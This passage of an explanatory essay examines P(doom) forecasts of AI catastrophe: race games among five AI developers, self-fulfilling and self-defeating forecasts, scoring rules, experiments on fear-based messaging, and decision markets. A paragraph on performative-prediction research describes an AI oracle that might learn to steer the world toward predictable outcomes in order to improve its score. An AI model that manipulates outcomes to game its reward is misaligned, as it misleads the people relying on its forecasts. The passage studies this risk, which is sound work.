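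Her most important restriction is that people can't take their own behavior as given when they reason about what will happen. The head of a fossil-fuel company can't take it as given that the heads of fossil-fuel companies will go on behaving badly, because the group includes the person reasoning. Similarly, the head of an AI company can take it as given that other AI companies will race, but not that their own will. This restriction is right, but it isn't enough to prevent a race. An American executive can take it as given that Chinese companies will race, a Chinese executive can assume the same of American companies, and both may race as a result.

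### Five developers

A small game shows how this can happen. Five companies each choose between holding back and racing. A company that holds back gets 10 points if at least three of the other four do too, because the world is then much safer. Otherwise it gets 0, because it has fallen behind its rivals without making the world much safer. A company that races gets 4 points whatever the others do.

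If all five hold back, each gets 10, and any one that switched to racing would get 4. If all five race, each gets 4, and any one that held back alone would get 0. Both situations are therefore stable, meaning that no company gains by changing course on its own. No mixture is stable, because when four hold back, the fifth does better by joining them, and when three or fewer hold back, each of them does better by racing.

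What a company should do depends on what it expects. If it thinks each of the others will hold back with probability *q*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least three of the four will is

4q³(1 − q) + q⁴.

The first term is the chance that exactly three hold back, and the second is the chance that all four do.

| Probability that each other company holds back (*q*) | Chance that at least three do | Expected value of holding back | Better choice |
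|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 3.1 | Race |
| 0.55 | 0.39 | 3.9 | Race |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 4.8 | Hold back |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 8.2 | Hold back |

A company holds back if it puts *q* above about 0.556. Five companies will therefore all race if each puts *q* at 0.5 and all hold back if each puts it at 0.6, even though their technology and goals are the same in both cases.

The game also shows why influence depends on who acts together. When everyone is racing, one company that holds back achieves nothing. Suppose three of the companies are American and two are Chinese. If the American government restrains its three, it still needs one more. If either Chinese company joins, four are holding back and the fifth will want to follow. In this game it makes sense to oppose a national pause and support an international one. But this assumes that partial restraint is worthless. If three companies holding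 back would make the world somewhat safer, the case for a national pause would be stronger.

Cheating could also destroy the good outcome. Suppose a company that raced secretly while the other four held back would get 12. Then universal restraint would no longer be stable, because each company would gain by being the only one to cheat. If one cheated, the other four would still get 10 each, but if two cheated, the remaining three would get 0 and would do better to race as well. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei insists any global freeze be verifiable. One good reason to insist on this is that inspections that reliably caught cheats would remove the temptation.

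Several of the real players say they would hold back if enough others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, when asked in January 2026, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Such statements are easy to make, and rivals may not believe them. The analysts Global Times consulted saw the American calls for a slowdown as a way to protect market dominance. If Chinese developers agree, their *q* for the American companies will be low, even if the Americans are sincere.

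An outside forecaster has to judge which expectation will prevail. Suppose the forecaster uses Ana's figures: a 5% risk if at least four companies hold back, a 40% risk if they all race, and a 20% chance of restraint. The overall probability is again 33%, but this is an average of two stable outcomes with very different risks. A modest change in what the companies believe about one another could move it most of the way to 5% or 40%. Knowing a great deal about AI systems would help the forecaster estimate those two risks, but would help much less with the chance of restraint. To estimate that chance, the forecaster needs to know what the companies expect of each other, which may depend partly on the forecasts they read.

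## What if announcing the forecast changes the outcome?

Forecasting rain doesn't affect whether it rains, but a president who announced a 70% chance of AI catastrophe might well affect whether one happens, because companies, voters and other governments would react. Announcing a self-defeating forecast makes the predicted event less likely. *Predictions Affecting Outcomes*, notes for a forecasting course, gives the example of a predicted crime that the police then prevent. Announcing a self-fulfilling forecast makes the event more likely. For instance, a poor credit score raises the interest a borrower pays, which makes the loan harder to repay. The sociologist Robert Merton made self-fulfilling prophecies famous in the late 1940s, and computer scientists now study both kinds of forecast under the name "performative prediction".

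These effects are a problem even for people willing to assign probabilities to human choices, because the forecast may no longer be right by the time anyone acts on it.

### A warning that lowers the risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone listens to one well-informed forecaster, Ella. Let f(p) be the chance of catastrophe once she has announced the probability p, and suppose that

f(p) = 0.5 − 0.4p.

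If the forecaster announces a 0% chance of catastrophe, people relax and the actual chance is 50%. If she announces 100%, they do everything they can to prevent it and the actual chance falls to 10%. Between 0% and 100%, each additional 10 percentage points she announces lowers the actual chance by 4 points.

If Ella announces 50%, the chance falls to 30%, so her figure is too high. If she anticipates this and announces 30%, people worry less and the chance is 38%, so her figure is too low. Her announcement is accurate only if it equals the chance that results from it. Such a number is called a fixed point. Here

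p = 0.5 − 0.4p, so 1.4p = 0.5 and p ≈ 0.357.

The accurate announcement is therefore about 36%. Ella could also find it by trial and error. If she announces 50%, the chance becomes 30%. If she then announces 30%, it becomes 38%, and repeating the process gives 35% and then 36%. The figures converge because each error is two-fifths the size of the one before.

An overall probability already accounts for how people are likely to respond to danger, but a fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays accurate once announced, also accounts for their response to the number itself. Toby Ord's published estimate of one in ten included the reaction he expected to AI risk. Strictly, it should also have included any reaction to his own book. This correction is tiny for most people who announce a forecast. If announcing certain doom would lower the risk only from 50% to 49.99%, the accurate forecast is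 within 0.01 percentage points of 50%.

### A warning that nobody can get right

Now suppose that governments ignore any figure below 30%, which leaves the chance of catastrophe at 60%. If Ella announces 30% or more, they act and cut the chance to 10%. No number she announces can then be accurate, because any figure below 30% is far too low and any figure of 30% or more is far too high.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example about COVID-19. Officials impose distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and the distancing then prevents that outcome. The paper traces the idea of an accurate public forecast as a fixed point to two 1954 papers, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Simon wanted to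 know whether pollsters could publish accurate election forecasts if voters reacted to them.

Their answer was that an accurate forecast exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump. The reaction can be drawn as a curve on a graph, with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. A forecast is accurate where the curve meets the diagonal, because the two probabilities are equal there. The curve can't start below the diagonal or end above it, because no probability is below 0 or above 1, so a curve without jumps must meet the diagonal somewhere. In the example with the threshold, the curve jumps from 60% to 10% at an announcement of 30%, so it crosses the diagonal without touching it.

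Real societies probably react less abruptly. Suppose that many governments and companies each have their own threshold, spread evenly between 20% and 40%, and that the risk falls steadily as more of them act. For announcements in that range,

f(p) = 0.6 − 2.5(p − 0.2),

and an announcement of about 31% is accurate. But Ella would not find it by trial and error. If she started at 30% and kept correcting herself, she would announce 35%, 22.5%, 54% and 10%, and then swing between 60% and 10% for ever. Her corrections settled down in the earlier example because the risk moved by less than her announcement did. Here it moves by two and a half times as much, so she needs to know in advance how people will react.

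Boeken and colleagues recommend a conditional forecast instead. Ella can say that the chance is 60% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act, and she will be right either way. This works only if the condition covers every way her forecast affects the outcome. If her warning also makes engineers more careful, whatever governments do, the 60% will be too high as soon as she announces it.

### When several forecasts would come true

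Alarm can also increase the danger. A high P(doom) might convince each AI company that its rivals are about to build something very powerful, and lead it to hurry. *Predictions Affecting Outcomes* gives a related example, in which a forecast of fast AI progress attracts investment, which speeds up that progress.

A self-fulfilling forecast can have more than one fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank, which its readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. They suppose that

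f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

When p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, one of the brackets is zero and f(p) equals p, so all three announcements are accurate. If the same curve described the chance of catastrophe in an AI race, Ella's announcements would have these effects:

| Announced chance | Resulting chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

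The 60% forecast is a tipping point. If Ella first announces a figure slightly below 60% and keeps correcting it, her forecasts fall to 10%, and if she starts slightly above 60%, they rise to 90%.

Ella can't decide whether to announce 10% or 90% on accuracy alone. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about this problem. In it, a start-up is building a machine to predict everything. An intern points out that the machine's answers will shape events, so there will often be several valid predictions, each leading to a different future. The founder suggests that the machine could pick one at random. The intern is appalled that the fate of nations might depend on a coin toss, and wants the machine to pick the prediction that leads to the best future, which would mean teaching it human values.

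The intern's point also applies to human forecasters. If either 10% or 90% would be accurate once announced, Ella can honestly announce 10%, and she has no obvious good reason to announce 90%. But this defence of hopeful forecasts works only when the hopeful figure is a fixed point. In the example where warnings reduce the risk, announcing 10% would leave the true chance at 46%. Ella would then be misleading people about a danger that her reassurance had made worse.

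### A better score for a worse forecast

Even a forecaster who knows how people will react may have an incentive to announce the wrong number. A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters expect their best grade when they report what they believe. The Brier score, which is based on squared error, is proper for forecasts of rain but not for forecasts that affect the outcome.

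If Ella announces p, she expects a squared error of

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p².

With f(p) = 0.5 − 0.4p, this simplifies to 0.5 − 1.4p + 1.8p², which is lowest at p = 1.4/3.6, or about 0.389. So Ella gets her best expected score by announcing 39%, although the true chance is then about 34%. Her expected error is 0.2278, compared with 0.2296 for the accurate announcement of 36%.

Another way of writing the expected error shows why:

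(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term is the penalty for being inaccurate. The second is the penalty for predicting something uncertain, and it is largest when the true chance is 50%. Someone forecasting rain can't change the second term, but Ella can reduce it by frightening people a little more, which pushes the true chance further below 50%. Announcing 39% adds about 0.002 to her penalty for inaccuracy but takes about 0.004 off her penalty for uncertainty, because the outcome has become easier to predict.

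Ella's exaggeration is mild and makes the world slightly safer. On the curve for the AI race, however, the same scoring rule would encourage a forecaster to announce that catastrophe is certain. That announcement gets the best score because it raises the true chance to 94.6%, which cuts the expected error to 0.054. Announcing 10% and announcing 90% both give an expected error of 0.09, even though the world will probably survive after the first announcement and probably won't after the second.

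Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, people could react to the forecast in a way that makes the best-scoring report inaccurate, even when there is only one fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring report is almost never accurate. In their simulations, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can give experts a reason to manipulate the world.

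These researchers are partly concerned with AI systems that might one day serve as oracles, which would make forecasts for people but pursue no goals of their own. An oracle trained to get the best possible score might learn to make the world more predictable instead of describing it. For questions with two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues design scoring rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as they like to a fixed point, if the forecaster's influence is limited. They show that this can't be done when there are more than two outcomes. Another option is to train the system to match the results of its previous announcements, without rewarding it for changing those results. This is roughly what Ella did by trial and error, and it leads to a fixed point if the process converges.

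Boeken and colleagues also show that conditional forecasts do not remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 60% without government action and 10% with it, but governments will act only if Ella puts the first figure above 70%. She reports 75% and 10%, and governments act. Nobody can grade the 75%, because nobody will see what would have happened without action. Her expected squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.24 if she had told the truth and governments had not acted.

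### Does talking about P(doom) make doom more likely?

Hardly anyone who states a P(doom) expects it to be scored for accuracy, but stating one can still affect other people. Nielsen complained that the term makes people at AI companies fatalistic. The LessWrong critic who asked readers about saying "Zimbabwe" has described in more detail how the harm might happen.

One of the critic's examples is a marriage. If a husband tells his wife he thinks there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years, she may take it as a sign that he doesn't believe in the marriage and answer that she would put it at 14%. He then raises his own estimate, and they may talk themselves into a divorce. The critic thinks it would be better to discuss what might threaten the marriage, or to ask whether the other person also wants to stay married and accept "yes" as an answer.

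The damage seems to come more from who gives the number than from the number itself. If a statistician told the same couple that 8% of couples like them divorce within five years, they might be relieved. The husband's 8% hurts because it sounds like a statement about his intentions. So the example gives people whose cooperation is in question a good reason to be cautious about announcing a forecast, but it gives spectators a much weaker one.

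The critic applies the same idea to the heads of companies and governments. When a leader says they don't expect others to slow down, listeners may conclude that the leader doesn't intend to slow down either. In the game with five companies, a few pessimistic interviews could lower expectations enough to start a race among companies that would otherwise all have held back.

But a leader who expects others to cheat has good reason to say so, because it shows why a treaty needs inspections. False confidence in rivals could be dangerous if it led one country to stop alone. Saying "they will never slow down" gives rivals a reason to hurry. A leader can avoid much of the harm by stating a condition instead, such as "we will slow down if they do," which helps rivals understand what the leader intends.

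Low numbers can do harm too. The critic has met people who give a low P(doom) because they think charging ahead is so obviously dangerous that humanity won't be stupid enough to do it. They expect caution, but listeners hear only that the danger is small, which is a reason to be less cautious. The critic compares this to Murphy's law, taken to mean that things go right only for people who prepare for them to go wrong. Again, the remedy is to state the condition by saying that things will probably go well *if* people are careful.

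So stating a P(doom) could affect the outcome in either direction, and avoiding the subject has effects too. One commenter in the same discussion described AI safety researchers who are cheerful in conversation and never mention how much danger they think everyone is in. Listeners assume they are optimistic, although some of the researchers think we are most likely doomed. If you ask them how large the risk is, they say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. Asking for a number usually gets them to say what they really think, even if they complain about the question first.

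According to the critic, Mowshowitz has defended the term as catchy enough to get people thinking about a danger they would otherwise ignore. The critic agrees that it does this but thinks other slogans and scenarios could do it better.

Another reply is that people can expect to fail and still try hard, like a school football captain whose team has to play professionals. The commenter who gave that example complains that people use the word "optimistic" for both a forecast and an attitude to work. Good leaders are honest about a plan's chances and keep looking for a better plan. The commenter concedes that most people confuse the forecast with the attitude, so announcing a gloomy forecast may be bad public messaging, but thinks the right response is to correct the confusion.

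This reply shows that a high P(doom) doesn't justify giving up, but people who hear one may still give up, and some might do so rationally. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents an economic model in which people who face a greater risk of human extinction become more impatient, and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. The risk of one's own death has a weaker effect in the model, because having children can partly or fully make up for it.

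A simple calculation illustrates the argument. If the chance of extinction is 1% every year, humanity can expect to last about 100 more years, and if it is 10%, about ten. Removing one percentage point of risk from this year alone therefore adds about a tenth as many expected years when the annual risk is 10% as when it is 1%. But this result assumes that the danger will continue whatever people do this year. A treaty that permanently removed the whole risk would be worth more when the risk was higher. Many people who campaign against superintelligence think they face a large risk that could be permanently removed, so the model gives them little reason to despair.

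### Do frightening messages make people give up?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how people respond to messages about AI risk, with 10,800 participants in Britain and the United States. Participants read five news items about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that read none. The items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the evidence for an effect was weaker. Participants remained more worried about immediate harms, and there was no consistent evidence that reading about existential risk distracted them from those harms.

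This is good evidence against one worry about P(doom), that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. It is much weaker evidence about fatalism. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main results concern what people believed. Someone can become more worried and still decide that nothing can be done.

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna reports an experiment she ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, one that moved from fear to hope, or nothing. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read nothing. Its readers were also the most supportive of a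 six-month pause in some AI development, the opposite of what we would expect if fear made people resign themselves to disaster.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Support depended partly on whether readers thought regulation would work, which fits the idea that people act on a danger when they believe they can reduce it. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles also said they were somewhat more likely to look for information about AI risk and talk about it. Johanna admits that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could explain part of the results.

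Similarly, estimates of the risk and support for reducing it both rose among the audience at the Harvard book talk. Kestin and Soares found that the share who strongly agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Of the 35 people who changed their estimate of the risk, 29 raised it. The shift was largest among people who had heard only a little about the subject, and none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. There was no control group, and people who had just spent an hour listening to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him.

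Campaigners have also found that people rate messages about extinction as less compelling than messages about other effects of AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Participants compared 18 messages on six themes, choosing the most and least compelling from four at a time. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

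A message that ranks last could still persuade many people to act, only fewer than a message about jobs, so its rank doesn't mean that it makes people give up. The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly.

Evidence about what people do, as opposed to what they say, comes mainly from research on climate change. The largest study ran from July 2022 to July 2023 and tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* describes its data set, which covers 59,508 people in 63 countries. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) report in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* that a message designed to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information about climate change the most. But none of the 11 methods got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees,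 and several made them do less.

That gap between easy and demanding actions is a reason for caution about the AI experiments, which mostly measured easy ones, such as telling a researcher that you support a pause. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found a similar gap with personalised letters about climate change, supposedly written by someone in the future. The letters could stir people's emotions but did not make them more likely to act.

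O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, offer some support for Nielsen's worry. They showed 521 British adults ordinary climate headlines and "doom" headlines, which used extreme language such as "climate apocalypse". People found the doom headlines more manipulative, and each extra point on the seven-point scale of manipulation went with intentions to cut their own emissions that were 0.13 points weaker on a five-point scale. O'Boyle and colleagues conclude that campaigners should reconsider such messages. But everyone in the study saw both kinds of headline, so it can't show how people would have behaved without the doom headlines. People who already had no plans to cut their emissions may have been quicker to call the headlines manipulative.

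None of these experiments varied a stated probability. The AI studies changed the topic or tone of what people read, and reading a frightening article is different from being told "30%". In a direct test, researchers would tell randomly assigned groups that a respected expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, at 50%, or at 50% without a treaty and 10% with one. They would then give everyone the chance to do something that takes time or money, such as writing to a politician. If fatalism is the problem, the group that hears only "50%" should write fewer letters than the group that also hears what a treaty could do.

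Nielsen was also talking about people who work at AI companies, and none of these studies examined them separately. Their reactions could differ a lot from the public's, because they know more about AI and have careers at stake. The only evidence about them is anecdotal. After one very bleak LessWrong post about humanity's chances, one reader wrote that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, and another said it would make them neither happier nor more productive.

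## Which probabilities does a decision need?

An accurate P(doom) may not help much in choosing a policy. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about a large maker of mainframe computers. Its planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast would not have shown them that customers were about to want laptops and games consoles.

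### What is a reduction in risk worth?

A policy is worth adopting if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, that means

(risk without the policy − risk with the policy) × L > cost of the policy.

To choose between options, a government needs to compare how much each would reduce the risk with what it would cost, and it doesn't need the overall probability. Suppose the government would pay $50 billion to remove one percentage point of risk, and a treaty would cost it $500 billion in lost growth. Its advisers Ana and Ben both report a P(doom) of 33%. Ana estimates that the risk is 35 points lower with the treaty than without it, a reduction worth $1,750 billion, so on her estimates the government should sign. Ben estimates that the treaty makes no difference, so on his it shouldn't. Another adviser, with a P(doom) of only 2%, might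 know of a $10 billion safeguard that would halve the risk. That reduction would be worth $50 billion, so this adviser could have good reason to recommend the safeguard despite having the lowest P(doom) of the three.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes this kind of calculation for a smaller disaster. If AI systems helped many more science graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and $8 million per death. A safeguard that prevented a tenth of the increase would therefore be worth about $10 billion a year.

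For extinction, L is so large that even a small reduction in the risk is worth a lot. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who acts on behalf of everyone and chooses how much to spend on making advanced AI safer. The planner would pay heavily to avoid extinction even if it were unlikely, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if some risk would always remain. That last result assumes a limit to how much better off extra wealth can make people. Without that limit, the gains from AI can outweigh the risk of extinction, although the planner would still pay a great deal to reduce it.

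Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their model supports paying a lot for each percentage point of risk removed, but their conclusion also assumes that more spending would reduce the risk, which people like Ben would dispute.

### Who needs the overall number?

People planning around an outcome they cannot affect need the overall probability. A 25-year-old deciding how much to save for retirement can do almost nothing about an AI treaty, but the chance that she will be alive to spend the money matters to her decision.

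Insurers are in a similar position. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. An insurer covering a $10 billion loss with a 0.5% chance of happening each year needs $50 million a year to break even. That 0.5% has to allow for the chance that regulators step in, because the insurer pays for whatever actually happens. (This works for disasters that leave someone to make a claim.)

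Funders who divide money between different dangers also want to know how large each one is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI if the technology advances rapidly, and about 30% if it advances slowly. But the best way to divide the money also depends on how much it would reduce each risk. Suppose $100 million would cut the risk from pandemics from 2% to 1.9%, or the risk from AI from 10% to 9.95%. The risk from AI is five times as large, but spending the money on pandemics would reduce risk by twice as much. The size of each risk is most useful to a funder who knows little about what works and starts by assuming that the same money would cut every risk by the same fraction.

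Some regulators set a maximum acceptable risk. Saeri and colleagues write that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would probably make precautions compulsory. (They used 10% to compare risks, not as an objective limit, and their definition of catastrophe was a broad one.)

A regulator who applied such a limit to the overall probability would run into trouble. Suppose releasing a new AI system carries a 12% risk, blocking it reduces the risk to 1%, and the limit is 10%. Forecasters who are 90% sure that the regulator will block it should report an overall risk of

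0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.1%.

This is well below the limit, so the regulator approves the release and exposes everyone to the 12% risk. To avoid this, the regulator needs to know the risk *if it approves the release*.

The economist Jason Abaluck builds such a condition into a proposal for regulating AI companies, *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). Several AI forecasting systems would have read-only access to each leading company's code, training runs and research notes, and would estimate the chance of particular disasters if current and planned research continued. In one of his examples, they estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. A high enough estimate would trigger a pause, and the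 company could resume once the estimated risk of resuming had stayed low for a set period.

Abaluck leaves the limit open, because even a modest risk of extinction could justify a shutdown, but he thinks a risk above 10% within a year would clearly require immediate action. He also accepts that such forecasts show only that some action is needed, not which one. Blocking a careful company that is over the limit could increase the risk if it lets a careless rival release a similar system first.

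### Does it matter whether the risk is 1% or 99%?

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a short online post, argues that even a 1% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe this century would make it the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and the other risks all seem less likely to cause one. The post also suggests that people would probably work on the same safety projects whether the risk was 1% or 99%, since we probably need to try as many as possible, and quickly.

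Someone who works on setting priorities replied that their experience was the opposite, and that they would rather have reliable, widely credible estimates than billions of dollars for reducing risk. Companies and governments need such estimates to decide how long to delay a release for testing and whether to race. When they consider racing, they have to weigh the chance of an accident against the harm of letting someone else get there first.

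To see how much the best choice depends on P(doom), suppose a government can either race to build advanced AI or go slowly. Going slowly halves the risk of catastrophe but adds a 10% chance that a hostile rival wins, which the government considers 40% as bad as doom. If doom counts as a loss of 100, the added chance of the rival winning carries an expected loss of 4.

| Risk of catastrophe if the government races | Expected loss from racing | Expected loss from going slowly | Better choice |
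|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.5 | Race |
| 5% | 5 | 6.5 | Race |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | Go slowly |
| 50% | 50 | 29 | Go slowly |
| 90% | 90 | 49 | Go slowly |

The government should change its mind at 8%. The post is therefore right that the difference between 50% and 90% doesn't affect the choice here, but wrong about the difference between 1% and 10%, which does. The level of risk matters because it limits how much a policy can achieve. A policy can remove at most one percentage point from a 1% risk. If Yann LeCun is right that the risk is below 0.01%, an expensive treaty is hard to justify even if it works perfectly.

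The starting level matters less when two policies cut the risk by the same number of percentage points. Cutting it from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% each add nine points to the chance of survival, so they save the same number of lives on average and are worth the same amount of money. A comment under the post says that both cuts would also make the expected value of the future ten times as large, but only the second would, because it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%.

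The post's claim about other dangers is also doubtful. Toby Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about one in thirty over the next century. A funder who accepts his figure could not use a 1% estimate to justify ranking AI first.

### When a pause is a bad sign

A decision needs two estimates of the risk, one with the policy and one without. Asking forecasters for the probability of catastrophe given a pause and the probability given no pause is not enough, because their answers could be accurate and still lead a government to make the wrong choice.

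Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to make safe. If it is hard, researchers see alarming failures and a pause in AI development is likely. If it is easy, few people see a need for a pause.

| | Chance that a pause happens | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to make safe | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| AI is easy to make safe | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Suppose there are 100 worlds, 50 hard and 50 easy. A pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 60% to 40% in the hard worlds and from 10% to 5% in the easy ones. If 40 of the hard worlds and 10 of the easy ones pause, the expected number of catastrophes is 16.5 in the 50 worlds with a pause (33%) and 10 in the 50 worlds without one (20%). The rate is lower without a pause because most of those worlds are easy.

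A forecaster would therefore be right to say that the chance of catastrophe is 33% given a pause and 20% given none. A government that mistook the 13-point gap for the effect of pausing would refuse to pause, although pausing lowers the risk by 12.5 points. If the government imposed a pause in all 100 worlds, catastrophe would follow in 20 of the hard ones and 2.5 of the easy ones, or 22.5% of the total. If it prevented every pause, catastrophe would follow in 30 hard worlds and 5 easy ones, or 35%.

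The 22.5% and 35% are interventional probabilities. An interventional probability is the chance an outcome would have if someone brought an action about, as opposed to the chance it has once you learn that the action happened. Statisticians write it with the word "do". If *h* stands for how hard AI is to make safe and D for catastrophe,

P(D | pause) = Σ P(h | pause) · P(D | pause, h)

P(D | do(pause)) = Σ P(h) · P(D | pause, h).

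The two formulas differ only in their weights. News of a pause is evidence that AI is hard to make safe, so the first formula gives the hard case a weight of 80%. Imposing a pause regardless of the evidence doesn't change how hard AI is to make safe, so the weight stays at 50% in the second formula.

Both pairs of figures are valid. Before anyone knows whether there will be a pause, the overall risk is 26.5%. Someone with no influence who hears that the leading developers have paused should raise her estimate to 33%, because the pause is evidence that they have seen something frightening. The people deciding whether to pause should use 22.5% and 35%.

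The error can also make a policy look better than it is. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, notes that people with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest taking the vitamin helps only a little, if at all. Ana's estimates of 5% with a treaty and 40% without one could have the same problem. If governments wise enough to sign a treaty would have handled AI carefully anyway, part of the 35-point gap is due to their wisdom, and pressing careless governments to sign would reduce the risk by less than 35 points.

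### Could a market choose the policy?

This distinction is at the centre of a long argument about decision markets. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. A conditional market refunds everyone's money if a stated condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments use pairs of conditional markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. An example in his slides for *Conditional Markets* compares the chance of war if the United States moves its troops with the chance if it doesn't.

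In the pause example, well-informed traders would price a catastrophe contract at 33 cents if there is a pause and 20 cents if there isn't. A government that followed the prices would choose the more dangerous policy. (Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, but a market in some lesser disaster could have the same fault.) Dynomight describes a similar problem with betting on nuclear war if President Trump imposed a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other. They would also take the order as a sign that Trump was in a mood to do other risky things, so the price would overstate the danger of the no-fly zone itself.

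Hanson named this problem "decision selection bias" more than twenty years ago and thinks governments can avoid it. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* he argues that it arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and then influences the decision. If the government decides by the price alone, at a time announced in advance, a pause can't be a sign that officials know something the traders don't. In the example, the prices would then be 22.5 cents with a pause and 35 cents without, so the government would pause.

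Dynomight doubts that putting the market in charge is enough. In Dynomight's example, a market decides which of two coins to flip. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 if the coin is flipped and lands heads. The coin with the higher-priced contract gets flipped, and buyers of the other contract get their money back. Coin A is slightly better, but a trader who expects people to find out more about coin B should pay more for B. If B turns out always to land heads, its price will rise, the market will choose it and the trader will collect $1. If it always lands tails, the market will choose A and the trader will get a refund.

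Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the nature of coin B a day before the close. By then, traders had indeed bid its price far above coin A's, but the prices were accurate by the close. Hanson accepts that the early prices were badly biased and says nobody should base a decision on them. If a government doesn't know when it will need to decide, he suggests holding a new market just before each point when it might have to, with "wait" as one of the options.

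A decision market can also make some choices at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast does not reliably reward honest forecasts, but that forecasters can have an incentive to be honest if every option has some chance of selection. Random choices also don't depend on what officials secretly know. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise approve. He expects this to correct the estimates for *not* making a change, but the estimates for making one could still be biased. In the pause example, a 5% chance of rejecting a good pause would raise the risk by 0.05 × 12.5, or about 0.6 percentage points. A company choosing a new chief executive might accept random rejection, but few governments would accept it in a decision about human survival to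 get better price data.

Hanson has the stronger argument about markets that actually control a decision. But governments rarely give markets that control, and AI policy is especially likely to follow the order he warns against. Officials would see the market prices, then get confidential results from a company's safety tests, and only then decide. Any forecast of what follows a government's decision can have the same bias, whether it comes from a market or a panel of experts.

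### Yudkowsky's substitute for P(doom)

Eliezer Yudkowsky would prefer to ask a different question. He says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates for the arrival of AI at parties, and then they started trading P(doom) instead. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his five objections.

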